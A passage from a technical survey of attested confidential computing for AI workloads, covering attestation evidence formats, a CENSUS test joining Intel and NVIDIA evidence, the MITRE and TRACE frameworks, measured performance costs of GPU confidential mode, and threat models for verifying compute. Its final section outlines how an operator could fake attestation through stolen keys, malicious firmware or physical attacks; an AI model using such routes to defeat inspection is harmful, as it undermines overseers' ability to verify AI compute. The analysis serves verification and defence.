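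The route that evidence takes to the relying party also affects whom that party must trust. A customer who checks an AMD report directly against AMD's published root key needs to trust only AMD. If the cloud company checks the report and returns its own signed token, the customer must trust the cloud company as well. Chip makers also run verification services. Spina and colleagues want every machine to disclose the route for each piece of evidence, because one server can use more than one. For example, the CPU's certificates might lead directly to the chip maker's root while the GPU's result comes from NVIDIA's online service.

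### Three shared formats

If five chip makers each use their own evidence format and 20 customers each read all five, the customers need 100 pieces of software in total. If a verifier translates the evidence into one common format, the total falls to 25, with five translators for the verifier and one reader for each customer. The IETF is working on three formats that would help, each covering a different part of the job.

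*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a format for a set of attested claims about a device. The claims are written in either JSON, a common text format, or CBOR, a compact binary one. EAT gives standard names to facts such as the hardware model, the software version and whether debugging is on. It is already a proposed standard, the first formal level of an IETF specification.

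EAT doesn't specify which claims a device must make, so industry groups write profiles, which are narrower rules for one kind of device. The profile from the Open Compute Project, a consortium that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, requires the nonce, the debug status and the profile's name, among other claims. It also fixes the order in which the claims appear. An IETF draft proposes another profile for GPUs and other devices attached to a protected virtual machine, on the grounds that outside verifiers need a standard way to read such evidence.

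*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a format, CoRIM, in which manufacturers can publish the reference values that a verifier compares with evidence. A verifier can then read AMD's list of good measurements with the same software as Arm's. The draft's five authors include one from Arm and one from Huawei, so companies on both sides of the rivalry between the US and China are already writing the format together. It isn't finished. Fioccola (2026) reviewed it for the IETF in January and had minor concerns. By then the draft had reached version 12 and the working group's last call for comments.

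*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a format, EAR, for the verifier's answer. It gives the answer as a "trustworthiness vector", a short list of grades under fixed headings such as hardware, configuration and executables. A customer can then write one rule, such as requiring every grade to be good, and apply it to any make of machine. EAR is still a draft.

None of these formats requires a manufacturer to publish anything, and none proves what code a published hash represents. If Intel published the hash of its TDX module in a flawless CoRIM file, an outsider who couldn't reproduce that hash from source code would still have to trust Intel about what it represents.

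### Following one claim: "debugging is off"

A debugger can read the memory that a TEE is supposed to hide, so if debugging is on, little else in the evidence matters. Intel and NVIDIA both let a verifier check whether debugging is on, but they mean different things by "debugging".

An Intel attestation report shows whether the host can debug a specific virtual machine. The host chooses this setting when it creates the machine and can't change it afterwards. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), which describes a test by the security company CENSUS, lists two fields for the setting in the token from Intel's verifier, `tdx_is_debuggable` and `dbgstat`. NVIDIA's setting applies to a whole GPU. An administrator can reset the GPU to switch on a development mode that relaxes its protections.

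Lundblade and colleagues set out five values for debug status in EAT: enabled, disabled, disabled since boot, disabled permanently, and disabled fully and permanently. The distinctions are useful because plain "disabled" doesn't rule out that somebody had a debugger attached an hour ago, and "disabled permanently" still lets the manufacturer turn debugging back on. A translator could fairly report "disabled since boot" for both the Intel machine and the NVIDIA GPU. However, EAR has no heading for debugging, so the verifier then has to include the value in a broader grade.

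| Stage | Intel TDX | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | The host can't debug this virtual machine | This GPU isn't in development mode |
| Who made the check in CENSUS's test | The processor, in its signed report | Software in the virtual machine |
| EAT value | Disabled since boot | Disabled since boot |
| EAR result | Part of a good grade | Part of a good grade |

By the third row the two sides look the same, although "boot" means the launch of one virtual machine on the Intel side and the last reset of a device on the NVIDIA side. The customer can no longer tell whether hardware signed the claim or a program checked a setting. By the last row, the customer can't even tell that the grade had anything to do with debugging. An auditor can still use the context in EAR to work out how the verifier reached its answer. But customers want a common result so that they don't have to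 check how it was produced, and most of them won't check.

An earlier draft of EAT (Mandyam, 2021) included a "security level" claim to deal with differences in strength, but the published standard dropped it. Each relying party therefore has to decide for itself how far to trust a vendor's claim.

The term "confidential mode" covers a bigger difference than the debug setting does. A CPU with TDX encrypts the protected machine's memory, but Gu and colleagues found that the H100 only puts its memory behind a firewall. A verifier can therefore truthfully report that a CPU and a GPU are both in confidential mode, even though somebody probing the memory would find encrypted data from the CPU and readable data on the GPU. Spina and colleagues, in a draft written to unify the field, expect a GPU's evidence to confirm that it is in this mode "with memory encryption enabled", so they seem to have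 assumed that the term means the same for both.

### Joining two vendors' evidence on Google Cloud

CENSUS ran its test in April 2025, on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs and H100 GPUs. The testers wanted one chain of evidence that covered both. Intel's composite service should have provided it, but it didn't work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems, so they joined the two by hand:

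1. The client sends a nonce. A server program in the protected virtual machine creates a key pair and a certificate, and puts the nonce and the certificate's hash into the free field of the CPU's quote.
2. The client checks the quote's signature back to Intel's root key and compares the measurements with known good values.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server uses the same certificate. It now knows that it is talking to the machine the quote describes.
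4. Over that connection it asks for the GPU's evidence. The server creates a second nonce, checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, out of development mode and ready for work, and obtains a signed token.
5. The client checks the token with NVIDIA's service, applies its own policy, and sends its job over the same connection.

This worked, but the link between the CPU and the GPU depended on the server program that connected them. That program chose the GPU's nonce, so the client had to trust it not to reuse an old report. Spina and colleagues propose calculating the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the CPU's, such as the client's challenge and the connection's key. The verifier can then work out what the nonce should be, which stops anyone from reusing an old report. Dishonest software could still pass the fresh nonce to a genuine GPU in another rack.

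The GPU's evidence covered the firmware on the GPU but did not show that the driver in the virtual machine was intact. A corrupted driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU, so the verifier has to use the CPU's evidence to check the driver.

CENSUS also tried to match the measurements to the code they represent. The testers rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source code and got the published hash. They could also predict the value of at least one boot register from a standard Ubuntu image. But Intel offered no official way to rebuild the TDX module and confirm its hash, and Google did not publish the source code of the firmware that starts the virtual machine. So even within a single server, an outsider can trace only some hashes to public code and must trust Intel or Google for the others.

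The field that should identify the TDX module's signer was empty. Intel told the testers that this is normal when Intel is the signer. A general-purpose verifier would need to know that convention, since an empty field from another vendor might mean that nothing was signed. The testers also found a bug in Intel's token service, which they describe as non-malicious, and they advise customers to compare each token with the original quote. The advice is sensible, but following it requires software that reads Intel's own format, and the token was meant to remove that need.

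Some of these problems may no longer exist. The machines were in preview, and Intel's current documentation describes composite attestation as a working feature. But a compatibility fix would not provide the source code of Google's firmware or a way to reproduce the hash of Intel's TDX module.

### MITRE's framework and TRACE

Spina and colleagues' framework is meant to organise evidence from any vendor into three layers. The first is the platform layer, which covers whether the TEE is genuine and its firmware acceptable, with a separate check for every GPU. The second is the image, which is the software the machine should have loaded, including containers and the files that configure an AI model's safety filters. The third is the running system, where monitoring software checks for kernel changes and unexpected programs or network connections, by default every 60 seconds.

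The platform and image layers either pass or fail. The runtime layer can also return an alert, so that operators can learn what behaviour is normal before they shut machines down. A failure in any layer fails the whole machine, and so does one bad GPU out of eight. Customers should then withdraw the machine's keys and replace it rather than repair it.

The runtime layer addresses the weakness of launch measurements, but it won't detect an intruder who stays within the program's normal pattern of behaviour. The framework also has no standard data to monitor from inside the GPU, because vendors haven't agreed on what a GPU should report about its own activity.

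The framework also distinguishes four kinds of consumer, who need different things from the same machine:

| Consumer | What it wants to know | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Whether its hosts run good firmware | The CPU platform only |
| Customer renting a virtual machine | Whether its own image started on genuine hardware | The CPU platform and the virtual machine's image |
| Company running the application | Whether its software and models are unmodified and behaving normally | Everything about its own workload |
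| End user | Whether it is safe to send data | Proof that the connection ends in a TEE, perhaps with a status summary |

End users are worse off in practice than the table suggests, because the proof works only if the encrypted connection runs all the way from the user to the TEE. Large websites usually end it earlier, at a load balancer that inspects requests and spreads them over many servers. Spina and colleagues say this affects most real deployments. They suggest simpler load balancers that pass the encrypted traffic through, or a second layer of encryption inside the first.

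No regulator or treaty inspector appears among the four. An inspector would need to see about as much as the company running the application does, without being able to trust that company. The design makes this difficult because the software that judges the evidence runs inside or next to the TEE and sends out only a signed verdict. Spina and colleagues have good reason to hold back the raw data, which can amount to gigabytes of kernel memory, some of it private. They recommend that the evidence include a hash of the judging software's rules, so that an outsider can tell if somebody has changed them. An inspector would still have to approve those rules first.

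The version MITRE published in May 2026 is a draft for public comment. Fr0ntierX and Invary, the companies that wrote it with MITRE, have a commercial interest in the kind of monitoring it recommends. The GPU part is guidance rather than a requirement. Future work includes covering training runs that span many machines, moving to CoRIM, and aligning results with the grading scheme that EAR uses. The framework would need the CoRIM and EAR changes to work with everyone else's tools.

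A second attempt is TRACE, a specification announced in August by OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing for AI. TRACE combines EAT, EAR and several standards for software identity and origin into a single record that stays with an AI workload as it moves between clouds. The record states which software ran, which policies applied, how sensitive the data was and which outside tools an AI agent used. Much of this is well beyond what a chip can measure. The hardware can attest to the software that wrote the record, but the statement that a policy was enforced is only as reliable as that software.

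TRACE's founding collaborators are AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. NVIDIA's absence is a notable gap for a standard about AI. The Linux Foundation will govern the specification, so OPAQUE won't control it alone, but vendors wrote it. OPAQUE reports 135,000 downloads of the software library in ten weeks but names no organisation that uses TRACE in production. Download counts are weak evidence of adoption because automated systems often download the same library again each time they test a program.

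### When the cloud provides no evidence

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer and workstation cards on cheaper marketplaces, give tenants no signed evidence. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested how much an ordinary tenant can find out with software alone.

Their method relies on the layout of the chip. A GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors, and the time one of them takes to read from memory depends on where both are. The tenant's program makes each multiprocessor read from many places in memory, one multiprocessor at a time, and fills in a table:

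L(s, r) = clock cycles that multiprocessor s needs to read memory region r

The program then summarises the table and hashes the summary together with its own code and settings. The result is a topology certificate, which anyone can check later without a GPU.

The timings are very stable, with a median variation of 0.09 cycles on an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours. They also differ clearly between chip designs. An old V100 has one undivided memory system, and the program found no pattern in it. A B200 is two chips in one package, and the program sorted its 148 multiprocessors into two groups of 74. A read within one chip took 278 cycles, and a read across to the other took 308. A provider who charges for a B200 but supplies a V100 would have trouble producing that pattern. Alpay and Alpay also add network delays to the certificate as a rough check on location.

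The evidence that a tenant can recognise an individual GPU is much weaker. The program told two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but they were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 multiprocessors and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so counting multiprocessors would have been enough. A verifier in a data centre with 100,000 identical GPUs would need to distinguish between GPUs of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that timings can do this.

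The paper states that the certificate doesn't prove anything about firmware. The certificate also doesn't show which other software is running, or stop the provider from reading the tenant's data. Nor does the hash guarantee that the timings are true, because the provider controls the computer on which the tenant's program runs. The provider could in principle alter the numbers, or replay a table that it recorded on another GPU, and the hashes would still match. The check is easy and useful for a tenant who suspects a careless or mildly dishonest reseller, but an inspecting party that suspects a state would learn very little from it.

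A tenant could write "B200" in the hardware-model field of an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), sign it, and send it to a verifier that also receives tokens based on NVIDIA's signed reports. The verifier could read both, but NVIDIA's claim depends on a key inside the chip, while the tenant's depends on timing measurements. A verifier for a mixed fleet therefore needs a separate rule for each source of evidence, stating which claims to accept from it and which attackers that evidence is trusted to resist. Someone has to write these rules by hand and revise them whenever a researcher breaks the security of one of the chips.

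## How much throughput and latency does attested computing cost?

Attested computing adds two kinds of overhead, which people often confuse. Producing and checking evidence takes about a second per server, and the operator can do it before the work starts. Confidential mode slows the work throughout. Over a 90-day training run, daily checks would take less than two minutes per server in total, even if the server stopped work for each one. A 10% loss of throughput would extend the run by ten days.

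An operator can't drop the encryption to save time, because the hospital's protection and the link between the CPU's evidence and the GPU's both depend on it.

Studies express the cost in different ways, which adds to the confusion. Suppose confidential mode cuts a server from 100 requests a minute to 80. The server has lost 20% of its throughput, but it would be 25% faster without confidential mode, and several studies publish figures of the second kind. To compare them, it helps to convert everything to

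throughput lost = 1 − (confidential throughput / ordinary throughput)

The 25% figure is still useful to an operator, who would need that much more hardware to get back to 100 requests a minute.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows calculation inside the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) compared NVIDIA's B300 with the mode on and off. Large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed with it on. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that never had to wait for the CPU took 7,038 milliseconds with the mode on and 7,029 with it off. This makes sense for a GPU that doesn't encrypt its own memory, although memory speed fell by about 9% in one test.

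The slowdown comes mostly from traffic that leaves the chip. Normally, a GPU can read data straight from the CPU's memory, but in confidential mode the data has to go through the encrypted shared buffer. On the B300, this cut the speed of copies to the GPU from 55 gigabytes a second to 11. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes a second on a B200 and found that only one CPU core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. Using more threads didn't help, and 16 threads cut the speed of these copies by nearly half.

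Slow copies matter less when the GPU can do other work in the meantime, so AI software normally starts a copy and continues without waiting for it to finish. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode the program has to wait, even when its code specifies otherwise, and that copies from the same program queue up behind one another. Software tuned to overlap copying with calculation therefore loses the benefit, and sometimes runs slower than it would without that tuning.

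Confidential mode also delays each submission of work from the CPU to the GPU, because it encrypts the channel that carries the commands. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on. When all eight GPUs in the server belonged to one confidential group, a submission took about 31 microseconds.

Confidential mode also slows traffic between GPUs in the same server. This traffic travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and Blackwell chips such as the B200 encrypt it in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption reduces the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18% and increases the time for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They report a 10% loss for operations in which all the GPUs combine their results, but their bandwidth figures for the most common of these operations,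 185 gigabytes a second without encryption and 156 with it, show a loss of 16%.

### Working through one decoding step

Asad and Grunseid ran the most careful comparison so far on recent hardware. They used one server with eight B200s, and each pair of runs used the same disks, GPUs and model files and differed only in whether confidential mode was on. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that confidential computing adds little overhead. They assumed the system was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

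A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word (and nothing to do with the signed tokens that verifiers issue). Each round of this is a decoding step, and a server usually runs a step for a whole batch of users at once. Asad and Grunseid propose a simple model of what confidential mode adds:

added time per step = submissions per step × 12 microseconds

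They tested a model with 9 billion parameters on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with eight users in the batch. For about 185 submissions, the formula gives

185 × 12 = 2,220 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Throughput fell 33%, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second.

The close match is weak evidence for the formula. Asad and Grunseid present it as a successful prediction, but they got the figure of 185 by dividing the measured 2.28 milliseconds by 12 microseconds. They say that 185 is the number of pieces vLLM splits each step into, but they report no separate count. The formula also does worse on their own test program, which was known to make 181 submissions per step. Confidential mode added 3.7 milliseconds to each step, or about 20 microseconds per submission rather than 12.

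The test program does show that the number of submissions affects the slowdown. NVIDIA's software can record all the commands in a step as a single "CUDA graph", which the CPU submits once. With the whole step in one graph, each step took only 4% longer in confidential mode, instead of 2.4 times as long.

Yin and Wang instead attribute the slowdown to small copies to the GPU. They profiled a 27-billion-parameter model on a B300, again using vLLM, and found 1,138 of these copies, which took an average of 1,389 microseconds each with confidential mode on and 32 with it off. The copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that confidential mode added to the profiled run. Submitting commands one by one slowed the server equally with confidential mode on and off, so they ruled out command submission as the cause.

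Both explanations could be right for their own setups, since the GPU, model and batch size all differed. But some of Asad and Grunseid's evidence supports Yin and Wang. At the end of each step, the CPU reads back the new tokens from the GPU, and in confidential mode everything waits for that copy. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread, the time per token on a single GPU fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without confidential mode. They also cite the slow vLLM run, which they had attributed to its submissions, as an example of what happens without this fix.

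Whichever explanation is right, much of the cost is a roughly fixed delay per step. If a step normally takes time t and confidential mode adds a delay d,

throughput lost = d / (t + d)

When d is 2.28 milliseconds, a server whose steps take 4.5 milliseconds loses about 34% of its throughput, and one whose steps take 15 milliseconds loses about 13%. Larger batches and larger models lose less because their steps take longer. Faster GPUs lose more because they shorten the step but not the delay. When Yin and Wang ran the same model on two Blackwell GPUs, the loss was about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, although the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. Unless the delay shrinks too, the percentage lost to confidential mode will grow with each new generation of GPUs.

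### From 35% down to 3%

Software causes most of the slowdown when a model is served in confidential mode on one B200. Asad and Grunseid ran an 8-billion-parameter model on the released version of SGLang, another popular serving program, and found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 34% to 39%. The GPU was busy 74% of the time in ordinary mode but only 57% in confidential mode, because it kept waiting for tokens to reach the CPU.

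After Asad and Grunseid patched the software, the performance loss on one GPU was within measurement noise for most settings. Across ten combinations of input and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. But they measured this with a 72-billion-parameter model, which has longer steps and would probably have lost less than the small model even without the patches. The recovery in time per token is better evidence that the patches work. The patches weren't yet standard in the released programs when they wrote in June 2026, so a customer who installed the normal version could expect the larger loss seen without them.

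Yin and Wang recovered part of the loss with a simpler fix, a single command-line option that stops vLLM from overlapping copies with calculation. On the B300, throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 on an ordinary server with overlapping on. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from turning overlapping off, since an ordinary server with the same option reached 4,153.

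When a workload runs on several GPUs, the encrypted links between them add overhead that software can't remove. Asad and Grunseid's main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token. With 32 simultaneous requests, inputs of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, the model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, where splitting each calculation makes the GPUs exchange more data. Four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so a customer can reduce both overhead and spending by using no more GPUs than the model needs.

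These figures are the basis for the claim that well-configured inference has a performance loss of 1% to 3%, and they apply to long answers. A model first processes the whole input at once, which requires heavy traffic between the GPUs, and then generates its answer with little traffic per step. The first stage is a larger share of the work when the answer is short, so the percentage loss is larger. With the input fixed at 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens, 7% for 1,024, 10.1% for 512 and 14.4% for 256.

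Most of those results come from single runs, and the noise is considerable. Two single runs with the same settings, including 2,048-token answers, gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. The 3% figure is more reliable because Asad and Grunseid repeated that test five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, and got losses of 3.6% and 2.8%.

The hospital's workload might well have a high overhead if it uses the model to turn long patient records into short summaries, because most of that work is reading. In a test with 256-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs lost 9% of its throughput with 4,000-token inputs and 14.5% with 32,000-token inputs. This pattern depends heavily on how the operator divides the model among GPUs. For a 397-billion-parameter model that didn't split its attention calculations between GPUs, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

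Confidential mode slows training more because the GPUs exchange data throughout. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid put the slowdown at 10% to 13%. Each step of a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, which is 13% longer and lowers throughput by about 12%. Steps took 11% longer for a model of similar size that divides its tokens among parts of the network called "experts", lowering throughput by about 10%. Both runs used 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which engineers use to speed up training, the first model's steps took 24% longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs, so patches like those that sped up inference wouldn't help.

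### Why other studies found different costs

Results for older GPUs also vary. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4% to 8% on H100s, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. Schambach and colleagues saw the same trend on an H200, but their losses were several times larger. With an 8-billion-parameter model and inputs and answers of 128 tokens, they found that throughput overhead fell from 62.8% to 35.0% as the batch size rose from 1 to 64.

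The figures, including the 62.8%, make more sense as the ordinary server's lead in throughput over the confidential one. The 62.8% can't be throughput lost, because that would have raised the time between tokens by about 170%, and the largest reported increase is 73.9%. On that reading, throughput fell by about 39% and 26%, which is still high. A small model on a fast GPU has very short steps, so a fixed delay takes up a large share of each one, and the software was a version from January 2025.

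In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues tested a single H100 that served three models but could hold only one at a time, so it kept swapping them. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31% to 41%. Once a model was loaded, it answered requests at the same speed in both modes. The difference came from loading the models, since every swap sends all the weights through the slow encrypted copy. With a 40-second deadline, the confidential server answered about 50% of requests in time and the ordinary one about 70%. With an 80-second deadline, both answered more than 90% in time.

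In a later H100 study, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a machine from Google Cloud and served one model at a time, without swapping. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model, equivalent to losing 15% and 17.5% of the throughput available without confidential computing. They didn't profile the system, so the study can't show what caused the slowdown. Of these studies, it is probably the closest to what a customer gets by renting a confidential GPU and installing ordinary software.

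| Study | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Serving language models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | One model at a time, heavy load | 15–17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models taking turns | 31–41% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Small model, short answers | 39% at batch size 1, 26% at 64 |
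| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Standard vLLM at full load | 13–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Small model, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | Large model, patched SGLang, long answers | 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training with 16-bit numbers | 10–12% |

The choice of GPU explains little of this range. The same B200 can lose 39% or almost nothing, depending on the model and the software. The loss also depends on how busy the server is. Yin and Wang also tested a service that received only 1.19 requests a second, and it lost just 1.1%, because a server with spare time can absorb the delays. This result is encouraging for customers whose servers are often idle, but it doesn't measure how much work a busy server can do.

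### Waiting times, loading, power and memory

Users notice delay more than throughput, especially the wait before the first token. Schambach and colleagues measured an overhead on that wait of 38.3% for inputs of 32 tokens and 11.2% for inputs of 1,024. Wang and colleagues report increases of 21.8% and 27.8% for their two models, but both tests overloaded the server. The smaller model's first token took an average of 280 seconds even without confidential mode. The other figures imply answers of about 1,000 tokens, so requests were arriving about seven times faster than the GPU could handle them. Most of the extra wait therefore came from a longer queue.

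In another test, which is more useful for planning, they kept a fixed number of requests in progress and gradually raised it. The 30-billion-parameter model reached its limit at 32 requests in confidential mode and at about 40 in ordinary mode. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode. Switching on confidential mode can therefore make a service running close to its limit far slower for users, even if throughput drops by only 15%. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

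Loading a model takes much longer than attesting the server. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a confidential B300 with vLLM's default loader. They cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that spreads the copies over eight workers, each with its own encrypted channel, and sets the workers up in advance. An operator restarting thousands of servers after a power cut, or bringing a spare into a training run, would save far more time with a faster loader than with a faster verifier.

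Long conversations can run into the same bottleneck. Servers often move a user's earlier context to the CPU's memory and bring it back when the user returns. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, confidential mode increased the returning user's wait from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off copy overlap reduced it to 413 milliseconds.

Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode doesn't affect energy use, but what they measured was power. With the unpatched software a GPU drew 543 watts in confidential mode and 687 in ordinary mode, because it was idle more of the time. It also produced far fewer tokens:

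ordinary: 687 watts / 11,137 tokens per second ≈ 0.062 joules per token

confidential: 543 watts / 6,805 tokens per second ≈ 0.080 joules per token

Each token therefore took about 29% more GPU energy. In a better-configured test, which lost only 1.7% of throughput, the energy per token was practically the same in both modes. Confidential mode also reserves 700 megabytes of a B200's roughly 183 gigabytes of memory, whatever the workload.

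Some models don't need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models entirely on Intel CPUs inside TEEs, and found that the TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. They calculate that this can cost less than renting a confidential H100 for some jobs. But the overhead of TDX rose to 12–24% on a machine with two CPUs, partly because the processors encrypt the traffic between them.

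### From one server to a fleet

If confidential mode reduced throughput by 10% on every GPU, a fleet of 100,000 would do the work of 90,000, and the operator would need about 11,000 more to make up the difference. At a 3% loss the fleet would do the work of 97,000 GPUs, and at 35% the work of 65,000.

The calculation holds only if a fleet behaves like many copies of one server. Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine and did not measure start-up or traffic between servers. Their ordinary runs also took place inside a virtual machine, so their comparison leaves out the overhead of virtualisation itself. An AI company that trains directly on its hardware would have to adopt virtual machines too, which alone added 2% to 5% overhead in Chrapek and colleagues' CPU tests.

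The assumption is reasonable for inference, as long as each copy of the model fits in one server. Large training runs are different because their servers exchange data constantly. In an ordinary cluster, network cards read and write the GPUs' memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this on the B200, according to Asad and Grunseid, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. The data goes through the slow encrypted copy at both ends.

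A rough calculation suggests that confidential mode could add seconds to each step of a large training run. Suppose many servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model on different data, and average their gradients (the corrections to the model's weights) after every step. At two bytes per weight, each server has 82 gigabytes of gradients, or about 10 for each of its eight GPUs. The usual method of averaging makes every GPU send and receive about twice its share, or 20 gigabytes. This would take 0.4 seconds without confidential mode, at about 50 gigabytes a second, but 2 seconds at the 10 gigabytes a second that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted copies, and nearly 6 at the 3.5 gigabytes a second they also report.

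The training step itself took 15.8 seconds, so the exchange could make it 10% to 35% longer, on top of the slowdown inside each server. Engineers normally hide most of this time by sending gradients while the GPUs are still calculating. That is harder in confidential mode because copying data makes the program wait.

Such estimates can be badly wrong, as an earlier one for GPUs within a server was. Before NVIDIA had released the software for training on several confidential GPUs, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) imitated it with their own GPU encryption programs in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.7 times as long on average, and 42 times as long for the largest model. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger pieces reduced that 42-fold increase to 3-fold. Asad and Grunseid later measured increases of 11% to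 13% on eight B200s using NVIDIA's own encryption and 16-bit numbers. They used different models and divided the work differently, but NVIDIA's encryption is evidently much faster than the imitation.

Lee and colleagues expected encryption on the CPUs to become the main bottleneck once training spans several servers, but neither they nor Yin and Wang tested this. The closest thing to a measurement is an incidental result from Yin and Wang. With NVLink switched off, NVIDIA's communication software fell back on an ordinary network protocol between GPUs in confidential mode and transferred about 10 megabytes a second, compared with 510 gigabytes a second over NVLink. The fallback is too slow for training, so the result is little guide to how a properly designed network would perform, but it does show that a fast connection between confidential servers still needs to be built.

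The planned remedy is a standard called TDISP, which would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly with a protected virtual machine, without the shared buffer. The CPU, GPU and network card must all support it, and neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang tested systems that had it.

An inspecting party needs a measured figure for the overhead even more than the operator does. Suppose the party requires confidential mode across 100,000 GPUs, and the operator reports that this reduces throughput by 15%. If the real reduction is 3%, the operator has spare capacity equal to 12,000 GPUs, which is well within the range that Baker and colleagues want inspectors to detect. Without tests on the same software and kind of network, the inspecting party couldn't tell whether the operator was inefficient or dishonest.

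## Does the evidence hold when the operator controls the machines?

How much a passed attestation proves depends on how easily the operator could have faked it. A customer like the hospital assumes that nobody is taking the servers apart, but a regulator or rival state has to consider that the operator might be. The operator has the building, the hardware, engineers who know it well, and years to work on it.

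### Two threat models

A threat model sets out which attackers a system must withstand and what they can do. In the commercial threat model described in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, a TEE should protect data and code even if an attacker controls the operating system beneath it. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but none makes this prominent, and many companies that use TEEs describe the protection wrongly. The RAND guide itself repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

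Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that researchers with physical access have broken the guarantees of the latest TEEs from all three chip makers. The vendors' defence is that they excluded physical access from the threats TEEs cover. Schneier rejects this because he thinks it is exactly what secure enclaves should protect against. Wombatech notes that the vendors also promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where a customer would most want that protection.

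| | Customer renting a server | Regulator or rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Main suspect | The cloud's staff and software, and other tenants | The owner, and perhaps the chip's maker |
| Suspect's physical access | Outside the threat model | Unlimited |
| Who chose the software | The customer | The suspect |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts owners into three tiers by what they can do. A company that wants to avoid reporting rules would mostly look for weak settings and software flaws, which signed firmware and similar features can address. A well-funded group outside any government could also attack some devices physically. A state has laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits, but Ansari argues that nobody could afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and therefore considers it a greater danger that a state alters a whole production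 run before delivery.

The lowest tier looks optimistic, because researchers, not intelligence agencies, broke current TEEs, and a large AI company could hire people with the same skills. The argument about scale is stronger, but it holds only if the operator has to attack every chip it wants to misuse.

### Stolen keys and administrators

A remote verifier sees only a signed report, not the machine itself. Anyone who has a device's attestation key can sign a report that lists approved firmware while the device runs something else. If the verifier checks only that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, one stolen key could sign false reports for any number of machines. If it also keeps a register of every device and rejects any identity that appears in two places, the operator needs a separate key for each chip it wants to misuse. Ansari's argument about scale then applies, so the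 register can give an inspecting party a good deal of security.

The key that a manufacturer uses to sign firmware is more dangerous, because every chip of that model will accept any firmware signed with it. Comparing measurements with reference values may not reveal malicious firmware. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware takes part in measuring itself, so it might hide its own changes. Even if the key never leaks, one side of an agreement between the US and China is likely to distrust the company that legitimately holds it. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to revoke the key and give a chosen verifier the power to approve firmware.

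Revocation also deals with leaked keys if somebody reports the leak. An operator that has extracted a key from its own server has a strong incentive not to report it. If many devices depend on the same key, revoking it also shuts out their honest owners, so a vendor may hesitate to do so.

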